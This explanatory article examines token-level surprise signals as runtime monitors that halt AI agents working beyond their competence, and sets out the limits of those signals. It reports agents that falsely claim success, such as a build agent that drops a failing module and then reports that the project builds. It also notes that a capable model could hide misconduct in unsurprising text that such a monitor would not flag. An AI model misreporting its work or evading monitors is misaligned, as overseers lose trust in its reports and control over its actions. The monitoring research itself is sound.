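# Token-level surprise as a runtime monitor for AI agents acting outside their competence

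## Language models, agents and runtime monitors

Token-level surprise measures how improbable a piece of text was under the language model that produced it. Language models write in small units called tokens and compute a probability for each one before producing it, so the measure takes almost no extra computation. It has drawn attention as a possible safety device for AI agents, which are language models that work through long tasks with software tools and little supervision. If a model starts giving low probability to its own output, the agent may have met a task beyond its competence, meaning the range of tasks and conditions in which it succeeds at an acceptable rate. A program that monitors the probabilities could then halt the agent before it does damage. Surprise is plausible but imperfect evidence of incompetence, because a model can give low probability to correct tokens and high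 probability to wrong ones.

### From text to the next token

A token is a word, a fragment of a word or a punctuation mark. Software cuts the input text into tokens and replaces each with an integer, its position in a fixed list called the vocabulary. The model, a large neural network, takes the whole sequence of integers and returns one number for every entry in the vocabulary. These raw scores are the logits. A logit can be any real number, and a function called softmax converts the full set into probabilities:

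$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

Here $z_i$ is the logit of token $i$, the sum runs over the vocabulary, and $T$ is the temperature, which controls how random the output is. The exponential makes every term positive, and the division makes the terms add up to one. Adding the same amount to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged, because they depend only on the differences between logits.

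If a vocabulary has three tokens with logits 4, 2 and 1, their probabilities at a temperature of 1 are about 0.84, 0.11 and 0.04. Lowering the temperature to 0.5 sharpens the distribution and raises the first token's probability to about 0.98. Raising the temperature to 2 flattens the distribution to about 0.63, 0.23 and 0.14.

In the last stage, sampling, a program draws one token at random according to these probabilities, appends it to the text and runs the model again on the longer sequence. A long answer takes thousands of these passes.

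A monitor can get two quantities from each pass. Surprisal is large when the drawn token had a low probability, and token entropy is large when the model spread its probability over many candidates. Both describe predictions about text, because developers first train the network to give high probability to the tokens that actually come next in a huge body of writing. A probability of 0.98 for a version number therefore means, roughly, that the number is the likely continuation of a line like that one. No part of the computation checks whether that version of the software exists.

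### The agent loop

An agent is a language model running in a loop with an environment. *ReAct* (Yao, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) gives an early description of this pattern, in which a model is prompted to alternate between written thoughts, actions and observations. An action, such as a Wikipedia search, returns a result from the environment, while a thought only adds to the text the model uses to compute its next step.

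Commercial coding agents work in much the same way. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the loop in OpenAI's Codex. A program called the harness combines the user's request and a list of available tools into a prompt for the model. The model responds with either a message for the user or a tool call, such as a shell command. If it is a tool call, the harness executes it, appends the result to the prompt and queries the model again. This may happen hundreds of times before the model produces a message, which ends the loop. The full sequence of reasoning, actions and observations on one task is called the agent's trajectory.

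Suppose that a user asks a coding agent to repair the build system of an unfamiliar C++ project, that is, the scripts that turn its source code into a working program. The trajectory might run like this:

1. The agent reads the project's README file and runs the configuration script, which stops because a networking library is missing.
2. It installs the library. Configuration now succeeds, but compilation fails on a function that a second library no longer contains.
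3. The README gives no version for the second library. The agent writes a command that installs an older release, and the release number is a guess.
4. The error message changes. After several more attempts the agent edits the build script to leave out the module that fails.
5. Compilation ends without an error and leaves an executable file on the disk. The agent reports that the project builds.

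The executable belongs to a small package that ships inside the project. The main program never compiled.

The story is invented, but its parts are common. The failure analysis in *BootstrapAgent* (2026), which presents a system for setting up code repositories, describes repairs that silence the current error by skipping a dependency or guessing a version. The misleading executable comes from *Build-Bench* (Zhang, Bajaj and colleagues, 2025), which drew 385 C and C++ projects at random from GitHub, kept the 148 that human experts managed to compile, and ran several automatic builders on them. Earlier tools had counted a build as complete if any executable appeared. By that standard, the best agent in the study, running on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, completed 85.2% of the projects, but it produced all the files on the experts' lists for only 67.6%. Models have improved a great deal since then, but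 a build can still finish without working.

Success rates were also lower on unfamiliar projects. The agent CompileAgent had built 89% of a set of popular projects, which tend to have good documentation, but Zhang and colleagues measured a rate of about 50% on the random sample, which included many obscure projects.

### Monitors, tripwires and what an alarm can do

A runtime monitor is a process that scores an agent while it is working and can raise an alarm before the task ends. A tripwire is a threshold on that score that triggers a fixed response when crossed. There are four common candidates for this response. The harness can pause, holding back the next command. It can make the agent replan, for example by instructing it to search the project's history for the right library version before installing anything. It can hand the trajectory to a stronger model, or it can ask a person, who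 may know which version the project used. A pause fixes nothing by itself, so in practice it allows time for one of the other responses. The right response depends on what is wrong. A stronger model helps if the agent lacks skill, but it helps much less if the missing fact isn't written down anywhere.

Checking the result after an agent finishes can work very well for builds. In *RepoLaunch* (2026), a second agent inspects each build and its test results, and when people reviewed 100 builds that had passed this inspection, they found only two incomplete. But a final check comes after the agent has spent hours working and made its changes, and many tasks have no test suite. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) argues for estimating reliability at every step because agents make mistakes early, confidently and irreversibly. If agents are confident when they make mistakes, those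 mistakes are harder to detect by looking for uncertainty.

An agent's own closing report cannot replace a runtime monitor. *Can Coding Agents Be General Agents?* (2026) found in tests on business software that an agent may almost always report success, whether its solution is right or wrong. Asking the agent to estimate its probability of success does not solve the problem. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (2026), coding agents that succeeded on 22% to 35% of their tasks systematically overestimated their chances. In one example, the estimate rose from 72% before any code was written to 78% partway through.

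### Where token signals fit among other kinds of oversight

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) treats monitors of this sort as part of a wider problem. Its *Technical primer* (2026), published on 2 December, defines the monitorability of an AI system as the degree to which people can tell from its actions, outputs and other evidence what it is doing and whether it is functioning as intended. Effective monitoring should catch mistakes, attempts at unauthorised actions and the pursuit of strategies that nobody sanctioned. *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (Pachocki, 2026) repeats a narrower definition in use at OpenAI, which concerns how well an observer can identify particular aspects of a model's actions, such as whether they will cause harm. Under AISI's definition, the agent with the broken build falls under mistakes, because it is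 acting outside its competence without any hidden aim or broken rule. A monitor for incompetence can be useless against deliberate misconduct, because a capable model might carry it out with fluent, unsurprising text.

UK AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*, a summary of a report from May 2026, lists four sources of evidence for a monitor: the model's internal activations, its chain-of-thought (the reasoning text it writes before acting), its external actions, and its communication with other agents. It does not list token probabilities separately. They fall between activations and chain-of-thought, since the model computes them from its activations and samples the text of its reasoning and actions from them.

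Taylor (2026) judges in *Loss of Oversight* that chain-of-thought is currently the most informative of these sources, that watching actions alone provides a minimum level of oversight, and that methods for examining a model's internals are still immature. Usually, another language model reads the reasoning text. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) report in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that this practice is now common, but they also found that many of the properties that make agents monitorable are weakening, some faster than they had expected. This weakening naturally leads to interest in additional signals.

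Token signals have three practical advantages. First, they are by-products of generation. *I May Not Have Articulated Myself Clearly* (2026) derives its warning signs for faulty reasoning entirely from the next-token distributions available during decoding, with no retraining or repeated sampling. Second, they don't need a second model, which would have to process the trajectory again at extra expense. Third, they are available before the agent acts. In step 3 of the example, the model must write out the whole install command before the harness can run it, so a monitor already has a probability for every token, including the guessed release number. *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* (2026), which applies the idea to models that control robots, reduces the tokens of one action to a single score by taking either their mean or the value for the least confident token. The choice matters for a shell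 command, because averaging over a dozen routine tokens can hide the one that was a guess.

Token-level surprise takes little compute to measure, so it would suit the first layer of a layered monitoring system, where it could be used to select cases for more intensive review. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes the company's internal monitoring, which has such layers. It starts with probes on the model's activations, followed by a reviewing model, an investigative agent and finally a human response.

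Whoever runs the model can read its logits, but a customer often cannot, which restricts who can use this kind of monitor. In the Codex exchange that Bolin describes, the user's machine receives the reasoning as a short summary and an encrypted block, so a monitor on that machine cannot score the reasoning tokens. This restriction is one reason for work such as *Monitoring Web Agents Without Internal Signals* (2026), which predicts failure from observable behaviour alone.

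### Measuring a monitor

Suppose the build-repair agent attempts 1,000 projects, failing on 200 and succeeding on 800, and a monitor gives each trajectory a risk score between 0 and 1. The operator must choose the score at which the alarm goes off. These invented counts show what four choices would bring:

| Alarm at or above | Failures caught (of 200) | False alarms (of 800) | Recall | False-alarm rate | Precision |
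|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 20 | 8 | 10% | 1% | 71% |
| 0.6 | 140 | 160 | 70% | 20% | 47% |
| 0.3 | 190 | 400 | 95% | 50% | 32% |
| 0 | 200 | 800 | 100% | 100% | 20% |

Recall is the share of failures on which the monitor fires. The false-alarm rate, as used here, is the share of healthy trajectories on which it fires. The rate per step can be much lower. A monitor that fires on 1% of healthy steps, independently from step to step, will fire at least once on about 40% of healthy 50-step trajectories.

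Precision is the share of alarms that are real failures, and it means little without the base rate of failure. In the bottom row, the monitor fires on every project and still has a precision of 20%, because 20% of the projects fail. *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do* (2026) gives another example, using a monitor that checks the records an agent leaves behind instead of token probabilities. In one comparison it raised an alarm on 186 tasks, and an agent running without the monitor got 100 of those wrong, which gives a precision of 0.54. The agent's overall error rate was 0.70, so the same number of random alarms would have hit about 130 wrong answers. Some of the shortfall was variation between runs, but the result is no evidence that the alarms picked out errors.

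Researchers usually compare monitors by AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which does not require fixing a threshold. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen failure gets a higher risk score than a randomly chosen success, with ties counting half. A perfect ranking gives 1 and random guessing gives 0.5. *Language Models Steer on Injected Uncertainty Tokens, but Fail to Self-Monitor* (2026) tested whether the confidence that four models stated during multi-step derivations could separate steps after an error from steps before it. The AUROCs were low, ranging from 0.50 to 0.60.

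An operator who runs thousands of jobs a day and can tolerate a false alarm on only 1% of the healthy ones has to use the top row of the table, where the monitor misses nine failures in ten. The monitor's AUROC is still 0.81, which many papers would present as a good result. AUROC doesn't show the problem because it averages over all false-alarm rates, including those that no operator would accept. A second monitor that catches 60% of failures without false alarms and ranks the other 40% at random against the successes would have a slightly lower AUROC, 0.80, but would catch six times as many failures at a 1% false-alarm rate.

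## Surprisal, entropy, perplexity and logit dynamics defined

A monitor can compare its threshold with any of several numbers computed at each token. These numbers often rise and fall together, but each leaves out information that another includes. Surprisal uses only the probability of the token the model wrote. Entropy uses the whole distribution over the vocabulary, but doesn't depend on which token was written. The energy score uses the raw logits, including their overall level, which is lost when they are converted to probabilities.

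### Signals at a single token

Surprisal is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that actually appeared. For a token $x_t$ that follows the text $x_{<t}$:

$$s_t = -\log p(x_t \mid x_{<t})$$

A token with probability 1 has a surprisal of 0, and surprisal grows without limit as the probability approaches 0. The natural logarithm gives surprisal in nats and the base-2 logarithm in bits. One nat is about 1.44 bits, so a threshold copied from a paper is hard to interpret without its unit.

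Token entropy is the average surprisal over all possible next tokens. To compute it, multiply each candidate's surprisal by its probability and add up the results:

$$H_t = -\sum_i p_i \log p_i$$

If four tokens have probabilities of 0.7, 0.2, 0.05 and 0.05, their surprisals are about 0.36, 1.61, 3.0 and 3.0 nats, and the entropy is about 0.87 nats. If the sampler draws one of the rare tokens, the surprisal is 3.0, but the entropy is still 0.87 because it does not depend on the draw. Entropy is 0 when one token has all the probability and highest when every token is equally likely. *Learned Hallucination Detection in Black-Box LLMs using Token-level Entropy Production Rate* (Moslonka, Garnier and colleagues, 2025) gives the vocabulary of one Mistral model as 131,072 tokens, so its maximum entropy is 17 bits, or 11.8 nats.

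Two simpler signals use only the most likely tokens. The maximum softmax probability is the probability of the most likely token, here 0.7, and a low value indicates risk. The gap between the top two tokens is 0.7 − 0.2 = 0.5. Some monitors instead use the gap between the log probabilities, which is 1.25 here and equals the difference between the two logits at a temperature of 1. The gap does not measure how probability is spread over the other tokens. It is zero when two tokens have a probability of 0.5 each and also when fifty tokens have 0.02 each, although the entropy is 0.69 nats in the first case and 3.9 nats in the second.

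*How to Speculate about Uncertainty in Agentic Coding?* (Grotov and Malykh, 2026) uses "gap" differently, to mean the log-probability of the top token minus that of the token the model wrote. This gap is zero whenever the model writes the top token, however close the runner-up was.

The energy score works on the logits $z_i$ themselves:

$$E_t = -T \log \sum_i e^{z_i/T}$$

Researchers proposed the energy score for image classifiers, to detect inputs unlike the training data. They treated high energy, which means low logits overall, as a sign that an input was unfamiliar. At a temperature of 1, the logits 4, 2 and 1 give an energy of −4.17, while 14, 12 and 11 give −14.17, even though the probabilities are the same. So the energy score keeps information that softmax discards. Only experiments can show whether that information is useful in a language model, because the standard training loss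 depends only on the probabilities and so doesn't directly fix the overall level of the logits.

### Averages, windows and maxima

An agent's trajectory contains thousands of tokens, and a monitor has to condense them. Perplexity, the most common summary, is the exponential of the mean surprisal over $N$ tokens:

$$\mathrm{PPL} = \exp\left(\frac{1}{N}\sum_{t=1}^{N} s_t\right)$$

A perplexity of 4 means that the model did as well, on average, as if it had been choosing among four equally likely tokens. *A Tale of Two Error Categories* (2026) uses "perplexity" for the mean negative log-probability, without the exponential. *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs* (Phillips, Gustafsson and colleagues, 2026) calls the same mean "sequence NLL" (negative log-likelihood). The mean and its exponential rank texts in the same order, but their thresholds are not interchangeable.

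Perplexity averages surprisal across tokens, so it can hide a single unlikely token. If each of 100 tokens has a probability of 0.9, the perplexity is 1.11. Lowering one of these probabilities to 0.01 raises the perplexity only to 1.16, the same as if every token had a probability of 0.86. Perplexity could likewise hide the guessed release number in the build-repair example.

Windowed perplexity applies the same formula to only the last $w$ tokens. A ten-token window that contains the spike has a perplexity of 1.74. The maximum surprisal reacts more strongly, jumping from 0.11 to 4.6 nats, but it never falls as the text gets longer. If one healthy token in 1,000 has a surprisal above 4.6, a healthy trajectory of 5,000 tokens will contain about five, and an alarm set at that maximum will almost always fire.

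For this reason, some detectors combine averaging with a focus on peaks. Moslonka and colleagues start from the average entropy of an answer. For each probability rank, they then add the largest contribution to entropy that a token of that rank made anywhere in the answer. They set the weights by logistic regression on labelled answers. *HALT* (Shapiro, Taneja and Goel, 2026) trains a small neural network on the token probabilities and averages its output over the 15% of positions where its response is strongest.

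Agents complicate this further because their reasoning usually has higher entropy than their tool calls, where syntax determines most of the tokens. Suppose a step has 900 reasoning tokens with a mean entropy of 0.6 nats and 100 action tokens with a mean of 0.1. If the mean entropy of the action tokens triples to 0.3, the step's mean only rises from 0.55 to 0.57. Grotov and Malykh therefore keep separate statistics for each phase, including the mean, variance, maximum, minimum, trend, and the means over the first and last tenth of the tokens.

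### Changes over time

Logit dynamics describe how these quantities move during a trajectory. The simplest measure is the change from one token to the next, $\Delta H_t = H_t - H_{t-1}$. It is very noisy, since entropy can fall from 2 nats to almost nothing between the start of a word and its end. A slope is steadier. For $n$ consecutive values with mean $\bar H$ at positions with mean $\bar t$, the slope of the best-fitting line is:

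$$b = \frac{\sum_t (t-\bar t)(H_t-\bar H)}{\sum_t (t-\bar t)^2}$$

If an agent's mean entropy is 0.2, 0.3, 0.5 and 0.6 nats in four successive steps, the slope is 0.14 nats per step. The rise can be worth noticing even if none of the four values is alarming on its own.

*ERR+* (Jiang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measures how much uncertainty a model resolves as it reasons. It adds up every fall in entropy larger than a small tolerance and divides by the logarithm of the text's length, so that a text does not score highly just for being long. On problems from the AIME, a mathematics competition, running mean entropy fell more sharply in correct solutions than in wrong ones. However, this comparison uses averages over many solutions, and two groups can have clearly different averages even when most of their members overlap.

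More direct evidence that order matters comes from Shapiro and colleagues, who compared detectors of false or illogical answers. Models that received only summary statistics for a whole answer reached an F1 score of at most 0.43, while models that read the token probabilities in sequence reached between 0.55 and 0.67. (F1 combines precision and recall, with 1 as the best value.) Length does not explain the result, since length alone predicted errors with an AUROC of 0.56, compared with 0.72 for the best detector.

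### Whose surprise, and at what?

Surprisal is computed from a model and a text, but the model need not have written the text. Papers on agents use "surprise" for three different pairings of model and text.

**A model's surprise at its own output** can be calculated directly from the token probabilities produced during generation. It can reveal uncertainty, such as when the model picks a release number from several plausible ones. At a temperature of 1, the sampler draws from the same distribution that defines the entropy, so a token's surprisal equals the entropy on average. Mean surprisal and mean entropy are therefore almost the same over a long text, and a monitor gains little by tracking both. The two can still differ at a single token, because the sampler can draw an improbable token even when the model gave the correct one a high probability.

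**A model's surprise at an incoming observation** measures how improbable a compiler message, web page or file was, given everything the agent had read and written before. A high value can reveal that the environment is not behaving as the agent expected. Suppose the model gives a probability of 0.95 to a success message and 0.02 to the first token of the error that appears. The entropy just before the message is low, about 0.2 nats, but the surprisal of the error's first token is 3.9 nats.

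Many observations are unpredictable for reasons unrelated to the agent's competence. A Git commit identifier has 40 random-looking characters, each with 16 possible values, so it carries about 111 nats of surprisal even for an agent that understands the project perfectly. Subtracting entropy from surprisal largely removes this problem, because the entropy is just as high when the model predicts a random string. An observation can also be unsurprising when something is wrong. The clean compilation would have been unsurprising to the agent whose build script left out the failing module.

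**A second model's surprise at the agent's output** needs only the text. The second model reads the trajectory and assigns a probability $q$ to each token that the agent wrote, a method that Grotov and Malykh apply to coding agents. If the agent samples from a distribution $p$, the expected surprisal under $q$ splits into two parts:

$$-\sum_i p_i \log q_i = H(p) + \sum_i p_i \log\frac{p_i}{q_i}$$

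Here $H(p)$ is the agent's entropy, and the last term, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how much the two models disagree. A high score may reflect high entropy in the agent's predictions, or information the agent has that the second model lacks. When the second model is much weaker, an expert solution can score as high as a mistake.

It isn't always obvious whether a study measures a model's surprise at its own text or at another model's. Shapiro and colleagues obtained probabilities by running the same labelled answers from existing datasets through eight families of models, so their results largely concern one model's surprise at another's text. Those results may not carry over unchanged to an agent that scores itself.

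### Many wordings of one meaning

Entropy can be high when nothing is wrong. An agent about to list the files in a directory may split its probability between `ls -la` and `ls -al`, which do the same thing. An agent starting a paragraph of reasoning can open it in dozens of ways. Token entropy counts all of these as different outcomes.

*Hallucination as Commitment Failure* (Yeom, Sok and colleagues, 2026) reports that token entropy within an answer from Qwen3.5-9B was close to zero at most positions and spiked at a few, for example where the answer called for a person's name. Some spikes came from competing answers and others from different ways of writing the same answer. When the correct answer was Saint Basil's Cathedral, the model assigned probabilities of 0.244 to "Saint", 0.115 to "St" and 0.131 to "C", all of which can begin an accepted name. Counting these three as one candidate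 would lower the entropy by about 0.51 nats.

In this case, though, the spread would have led a program that always took the most probable token to start a wrong answer. That answer's first token, "Mos", had a probability of 0.312, which was less than the combined probability of the correct answer's spellings but more than that of any one of them.

Semantic entropy tries to measure uncertainty about meaning alone. A program samples several complete answers to the same question. A second model, trained to judge whether one sentence implies another, then compares them, and answers that imply each other go into the same cluster. The entropy runs over the clusters $c$:

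$$SE = -\sum_c p(c)\log p(c)$$

The simplest estimate of $p(c)$ is the share of samples in cluster $c$. Suppose ten samples are all worded differently, but eight name one city and two name another. The entropy over the ten strings is 2.3 nats, while the semantic entropy is 0.5 nats.

Sampling ten answers instead of one takes nine extra generations per step, or 1,800 over a 200-step trajectory. The answers must also be compared. Ten answers form 45 pairs, which require up to 90 checks if the program tests every pair in both directions. Sampling alternative commands is safe as long as the harness doesn't run them. However, a model that compares sentences may fail to detect that two shell scripts have the same effect.

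Phillips and colleagues also test the semantic entropy probe, a simple classifier that uses the model's internal activations for the prompt to predict whether semantic entropy would be high. The probe takes less compute because it avoids repeated sampling, but it needs training data and access to the activations. Neither semantic entropy nor the probe helps when a model gives the same wrong answer every time. In the tests on trivia questions, many of Qwen3-4B's answers had a semantic entropy near zero, including some wrong ones.

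### What temperature and truncation do to the numbers

Temperature changes every signal that a monitor computes from the final probabilities. For example, the logits 4, 2 and 1 give an entropy of 0.52 nats at a temperature of 1, 0.11 nats at 0.5 and 0.91 nats at 2. The model's confidence is the same in all three cases because the logits are the same.

Many systems avoid this by reporting probabilities from the raw logits, as if the temperature were 1. Moslonka and colleagues describe this as typical of OpenAI's API and of vLLM, a widely used program for running open-weight models. But vLLM also has a mode that returns values calculated after applying the temperature and removing any candidate tokens. If only one token remains, its surprisal is 0, even if its raw probability was 0.4. Switching modes can therefore change which tokens a monitor flags, even if its threshold stays the same.

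Another error arises because APIs that return probabilities usually give only the top $K$ tokens, often 20. *Certain but not Probable?* (2025) notes that entropy computed from such a list is likely to be slightly too low. In the earlier example, using only the top two tokens gives 0.57 nats instead of 0.87. Rescaling their probabilities to sum to one gives 0.53, so monitors must also use the same rescaling rule for their entropies to be comparable.

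The 20 most likely tokens are usually enough to capture nearly all of the probability. Shapiro and colleagues found that the top 20 held between 95% and 99.7% of it in twelve models, compared with 57% to 65% for the top token alone. Moslonka and colleagues examined 180,000 tokens from a Mistral model and found that the median share outside the top ten was below 0.0001.

These are typical values, and a monitor for incompetence depends on the unusual positions. Moslonka and colleagues give an upper bound for the missing entropy, which assumes that the missing probability $Q$ is spread evenly over the $M$ remaining candidates:

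$$\Delta H \le Q\,(\log M - \log Q)$$

If 5% of the probability is missing and the sampler allows 30 further tokens, the error is at most 0.32 nats. If the whole vocabulary of 131,072 tokens remains possible, the error can reach 0.74 nats. The error tends to be largest where the distribution is flattest, so truncation tends to understate uncertainty most where it is highest.

### Access and cost

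| Signal | Access needed | Extra work per step |
|---|---|---|
| Surprisal, perplexity, windowed perplexity | Probability of each written token | Almost none |
| Maximum softmax probability, top-two gap | Top two probabilities | Almost none |
| Token entropy | Full distribution, or the top 20 as an approximation | Almost none |
| Energy score | Full logits | Almost none |
| Slopes and changes | Same as the underlying signal | Almost none |
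| Surprise at an observation | Probabilities for input tokens | Little, if the server keeps them while reading the input |
| Second model's surprise | Text only | One reading of the new text by the second model |
| Semantic entropy | Text, and the ability to sample again | Several generations and many comparisons |

The overhead is almost zero only if the server reduces each token's distribution to a single number before sending it. Sending all the logits for a vocabulary of 131,072 tokens, at four bytes each, takes half a megabyte per token, or about 2.6 gigabytes for a 5,000-token trajectory.

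Anyone who runs an open-weight model can get all of these signals. vLLM has one setting for how many log-probabilities to return for each output token and another for each prompt token. An agent's observations enter the model as part of the prompt, so the second setting can be used to measure the surprisal of what the agent reads.

Customers of the leading closed models get much less. OpenAI's *Changelog* (2026) states that GPT-6 Astra, released on 3 September, does not support log-probabilities. For the other GPT-6 models, OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* tells developers to remove log-probability requests unless they set reasoning effort to "none". GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna allow that setting, but GPT-6.1 Sol does not. Customers must therefore turn off the model's reasoning to get token probabilities. In the Responses API, OpenAI's main interface, the log-probability option applies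 to message text, so it may not cover the tool calls through which an agent acts.

Even a supported option can be unreliable. In the developer forum thread *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, users who tested models from GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.4 generally got the probability of the written token, which is enough to compute surprisal. But several models returned server errors when users requested two or more alternatives, and entropy can't be computed from the written token's probability alone.

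Anthropic offers a compatibility layer for software written for OpenAI's interface. According to Anthropic's *OpenAI SDK compatibility*, this layer ignores requests for log-probabilities and always leaves the corresponding response field empty.

Google's *Unlock Gemini’s reasoning* introduced log-probabilities on Vertex AI, its cloud platform, as a way to examine the model's choices. When J_Kvt asked why they had disappeared in *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models (3.1 Pro, 3.6 Flash)*, a thread on Google's developer forum, the reply was that the Gemini 3 series intentionally no longer returns them. Users in another thread, *Were Logprobs disabled for Gemini 3/3.1 in Vertex API?*, reported that the feature had worked until the day it began to return errors. A monitor that depends on a supplier's probabilities can therefore stop working suddenly, so the harness needs a rule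 for what the agent may do when the score is missing.

For most closed agents, this leaves methods that read only text. One method measures a second model's surprise at the text. *Pinocchio* (Hayes, Pal and colleagues, 2026) instead trains a model on answers from seven language models to estimate whether an answer is correct. The trained model reached an AUROC of 0.862 on new answers from the same seven models. It needs one pass over the text and no access to the original model's probabilities, but its score predicts correctness rather than measuring surprise.

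## Being outside one's competence, being surprised and being wrong

A tripwire on token-level surprise can detect incompetence only if incompetence tends to raise surprise. The argument that it does has three premises and a conclusion:

1. A system working beyond its competence meets unfamiliar inputs.
2. Unfamiliar inputs make the system spread its predictions over many options.
3. This spread stands out from the normal variation in the system's predictions.
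4. Therefore, a threshold on surprise detects incompetence.

The build-repair agent's guess at a release number fits the argument well, but each of the three premises has exceptions. If each premise held in 80% of cases, independently of the others, all three would hold in only about half of cases.

### Four properties that can come apart

The argument connects competence, familiarity, uncertainty and error. An agent is competent at a task if it succeeds at an acceptable rate, so a task can be within its competence even if one attempt in twenty fails. The agent may also occasionally succeed by luck at a task outside its competence. Familiarity describes how an input relates to the training data, and an input from a different distribution is out-of-distribution (OOD). Uncertainty is a property of the model's output probabilities. An error is an output that differs from the correct one.

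Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022), in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, give a formal version of the difference between familiarity and error. For a classifier $f$ and a function $\Omega$ that returns the correct answer, they define the model's scope as the set of inputs on which it is right:

$$\mathcal{D}_f = \{x : f(x) = \Omega(x)\}$$

An ideal runtime monitor would accept every input the model handles correctly and reject all others. Which inputs those are depends on the model's weights, whereas the definition of out-of-distribution (OOD) depends only on the training data. An agent that samples its output can be right on one attempt and wrong on the next, even on the same input, so a success rate describes its scope better than a fixed set of inputs.

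Engineers also specify the conditions a system is meant for, and these can differ from what it was trained on. In *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026) studied a network that finds the runway in images taken during landing. Only about 64% of their 12,212 training images met the conditions they had specified for the system.

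There is also no sharp boundary between familiar and unfamiliar inputs. When Guérin and colleagues brightened a set of test images, a classifier's accuracy fell from 94% on the originals to 80%, 55% and 38% at brightness factors of 2, 3 and 4. The images do not clearly become OOD at any one of these steps. It is even harder to tell which inputs are OOD for a language model trained on much of the public internet. For example, the source code of an obscure C++ project may be in the training data, even though its combination with a particular compiler and operating system is new.

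### Familiar and unfamiliar tasks

If the first premise were true without exception, every task beyond an agent's competence would be unfamiliar. For the tripwire to avoid false alarms, every unfamiliar task would also have to be beyond its competence. All four combinations occur:

| | Within the agent's competence | Beyond the agent's competence |
|---|---|---|
| **Familiar** | Adding a missing import to a Python web application | Deleting old log files on a server where, unknown to the agent, a billing program still reads them |
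| **Unfamiliar** | Editing a configuration format invented last month, with clear documentation in the repository | Compiling for a private chip whose compiler has no public documentation |

A monitor that detects unfamiliarity perfectly would miss the deleted log files and raise a false alarm on the new configuration format. The log files are the more serious problem because the fact that makes the task dangerous appears nowhere in the text the agent reads, so it can't affect token-level surprise.

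Guérin and colleagues tested how well detecting out-of-distribution (OOD) images catches image classifiers' errors. They paired three training datasets with nine sets of OOD images each and tested two networks, giving 54 combinations. Some OOD images showed new kinds of object, some were familiar images with altered brightness, blur or resolution, and others contained small changes designed to cause mistakes. The researchers used the true labels to simulate a perfect OOD detector and measured its recall, the share of the classifiers' errors it caught. When the OOD images showed new kinds of object, which the classifiers could not label correctly, median recall was still below 93% because the classifiers also made errors on familiar images. Recall was lower for the altered images and deliberate attacks, and the detector also rejected many images that the classifiers had labelled correctly.

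These shares depend on the mix of images in the test. Suppose an agent fails on 4% of 950 familiar tasks and 40% of 50 unfamiliar ones. It then fails on 38 familiar tasks and 20 unfamiliar ones. A perfect detector of unfamiliarity would catch only 20 of the 58 failures, and 30 of its 50 alarms would be false. The agent is ten times as likely to fail on an unfamiliar task, but most of its failures are on familiar tasks because there are so many more of them.

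In *What Did I Learn?*, Braat, Buermann and colleagues (2025) tried to estimate competence directly from the training data. They trained a network on data from Singapore to plan a self-driving car's path, then tested it in Boston. They calculated a competence score for each scene by multiplying coverage by one minus the scene's complexity. Coverage was how often the scene's combination of road features appeared in training, up to a cap. The score's correlation with four measures of planning error was between −0.09 and −0.10, so it accounted for about 1% of the variation. In one scene, the planner correctly kept the car still behind the vehicle in front despite a low score. The weak result is partly due to the crude coverage measure, which used only nine patterns and ignored traffic lights.

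A defender of the tripwire could narrow the first premise to incompetence caused by gaps in the training data. That would make the premise more plausible, but the tripwire would cover fewer failures.

### What a model's uncertainty is about

The second premise is that unfamiliar inputs spread out a model's predictions. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that this confuses two kinds of uncertainty. A classifier trained on cats and dogs computes how likely an image is to be a cat rather than a dog, but nothing in its training teaches it to judge whether the image belongs with the training data. If a picture of an aeroplane has features that separate dogs from cats, the classifier can confidently label it a dog.

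To measure the effect, Li and colleagues tested 14 image models, using the 1,000 categories of ImageNet-1K, a standard dataset, as the familiar data. The unfamiliar images came from ImageNet categories outside the 1,000, a set of close-up textures, and iNaturalist photographs of plants and animals. They scored every image by maximum softmax probability, largest logit, entropy and energy. For each score, they set a threshold that accepted 95% of the familiar images, then counted how many unfamiliar images it also accepted.

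Maximum softmax probability accepted 66.5% of the unfamiliar images on average, and the other three scores each averaged above 60%. Papers on OOD detection call this figure the false-positive rate at 95% recall, because they count familiar images as the positives. An alarm meant to fire on unfamiliar images would therefore catch about a third of them, with false alarms on 5% of familiar images. Random alarms at that rate would catch only 5% of unfamiliar images, so the score is informative, but it misses most of them. The largest model, pre-trained on internet-scale data, did better but still accepted between 45% and 56% of the unfamiliar images in each set.

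Familiar images that fit several categories produced high uncertainty, and the uncertainty scores barely separated them from unfamiliar ones, with an AUROC of around 0.6. The scores also did little better than chance at detecting unfamiliar images of striped textures, because the models were as confident on these as on familiar images. In a small demonstration, a network learned to distinguish cars from trucks, then labelled dogs as trucks as confidently as it labelled real trucks.

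The study also includes a test on BART, a language model trained to decide whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it or does neither. With the threshold again set to accept 95% of familiar examples, the four scores accepted 95% to 96% of examples from SNLI, a dataset built from image captions, so they detected these no better than chance. They accepted 83% to 88% of examples from QNLI, which comes from questions about Wikipedia articles. But SNLI sets the same task as BART's training data, so BART may well answer its examples correctly. If it does, an alarm on them would be a false alarm in a monitor for incompetence. The image result is harder to dismiss, because a classifier is always wrong about an object outside its categories.

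Unlike these classifiers, which have to choose one of their categories, language models can write "I don't know". They have also trained on far more varied data. Li and colleagues found across 54 image models that more accurate models were generally better at detecting unfamiliar images. But a next-token distribution contains no separate estimate of whether the situation is familiar. For example, an agent that reads "module not found" in the output of an unfamiliar build tool may give a probability of 0.97 to the install command that usually follows such a message.

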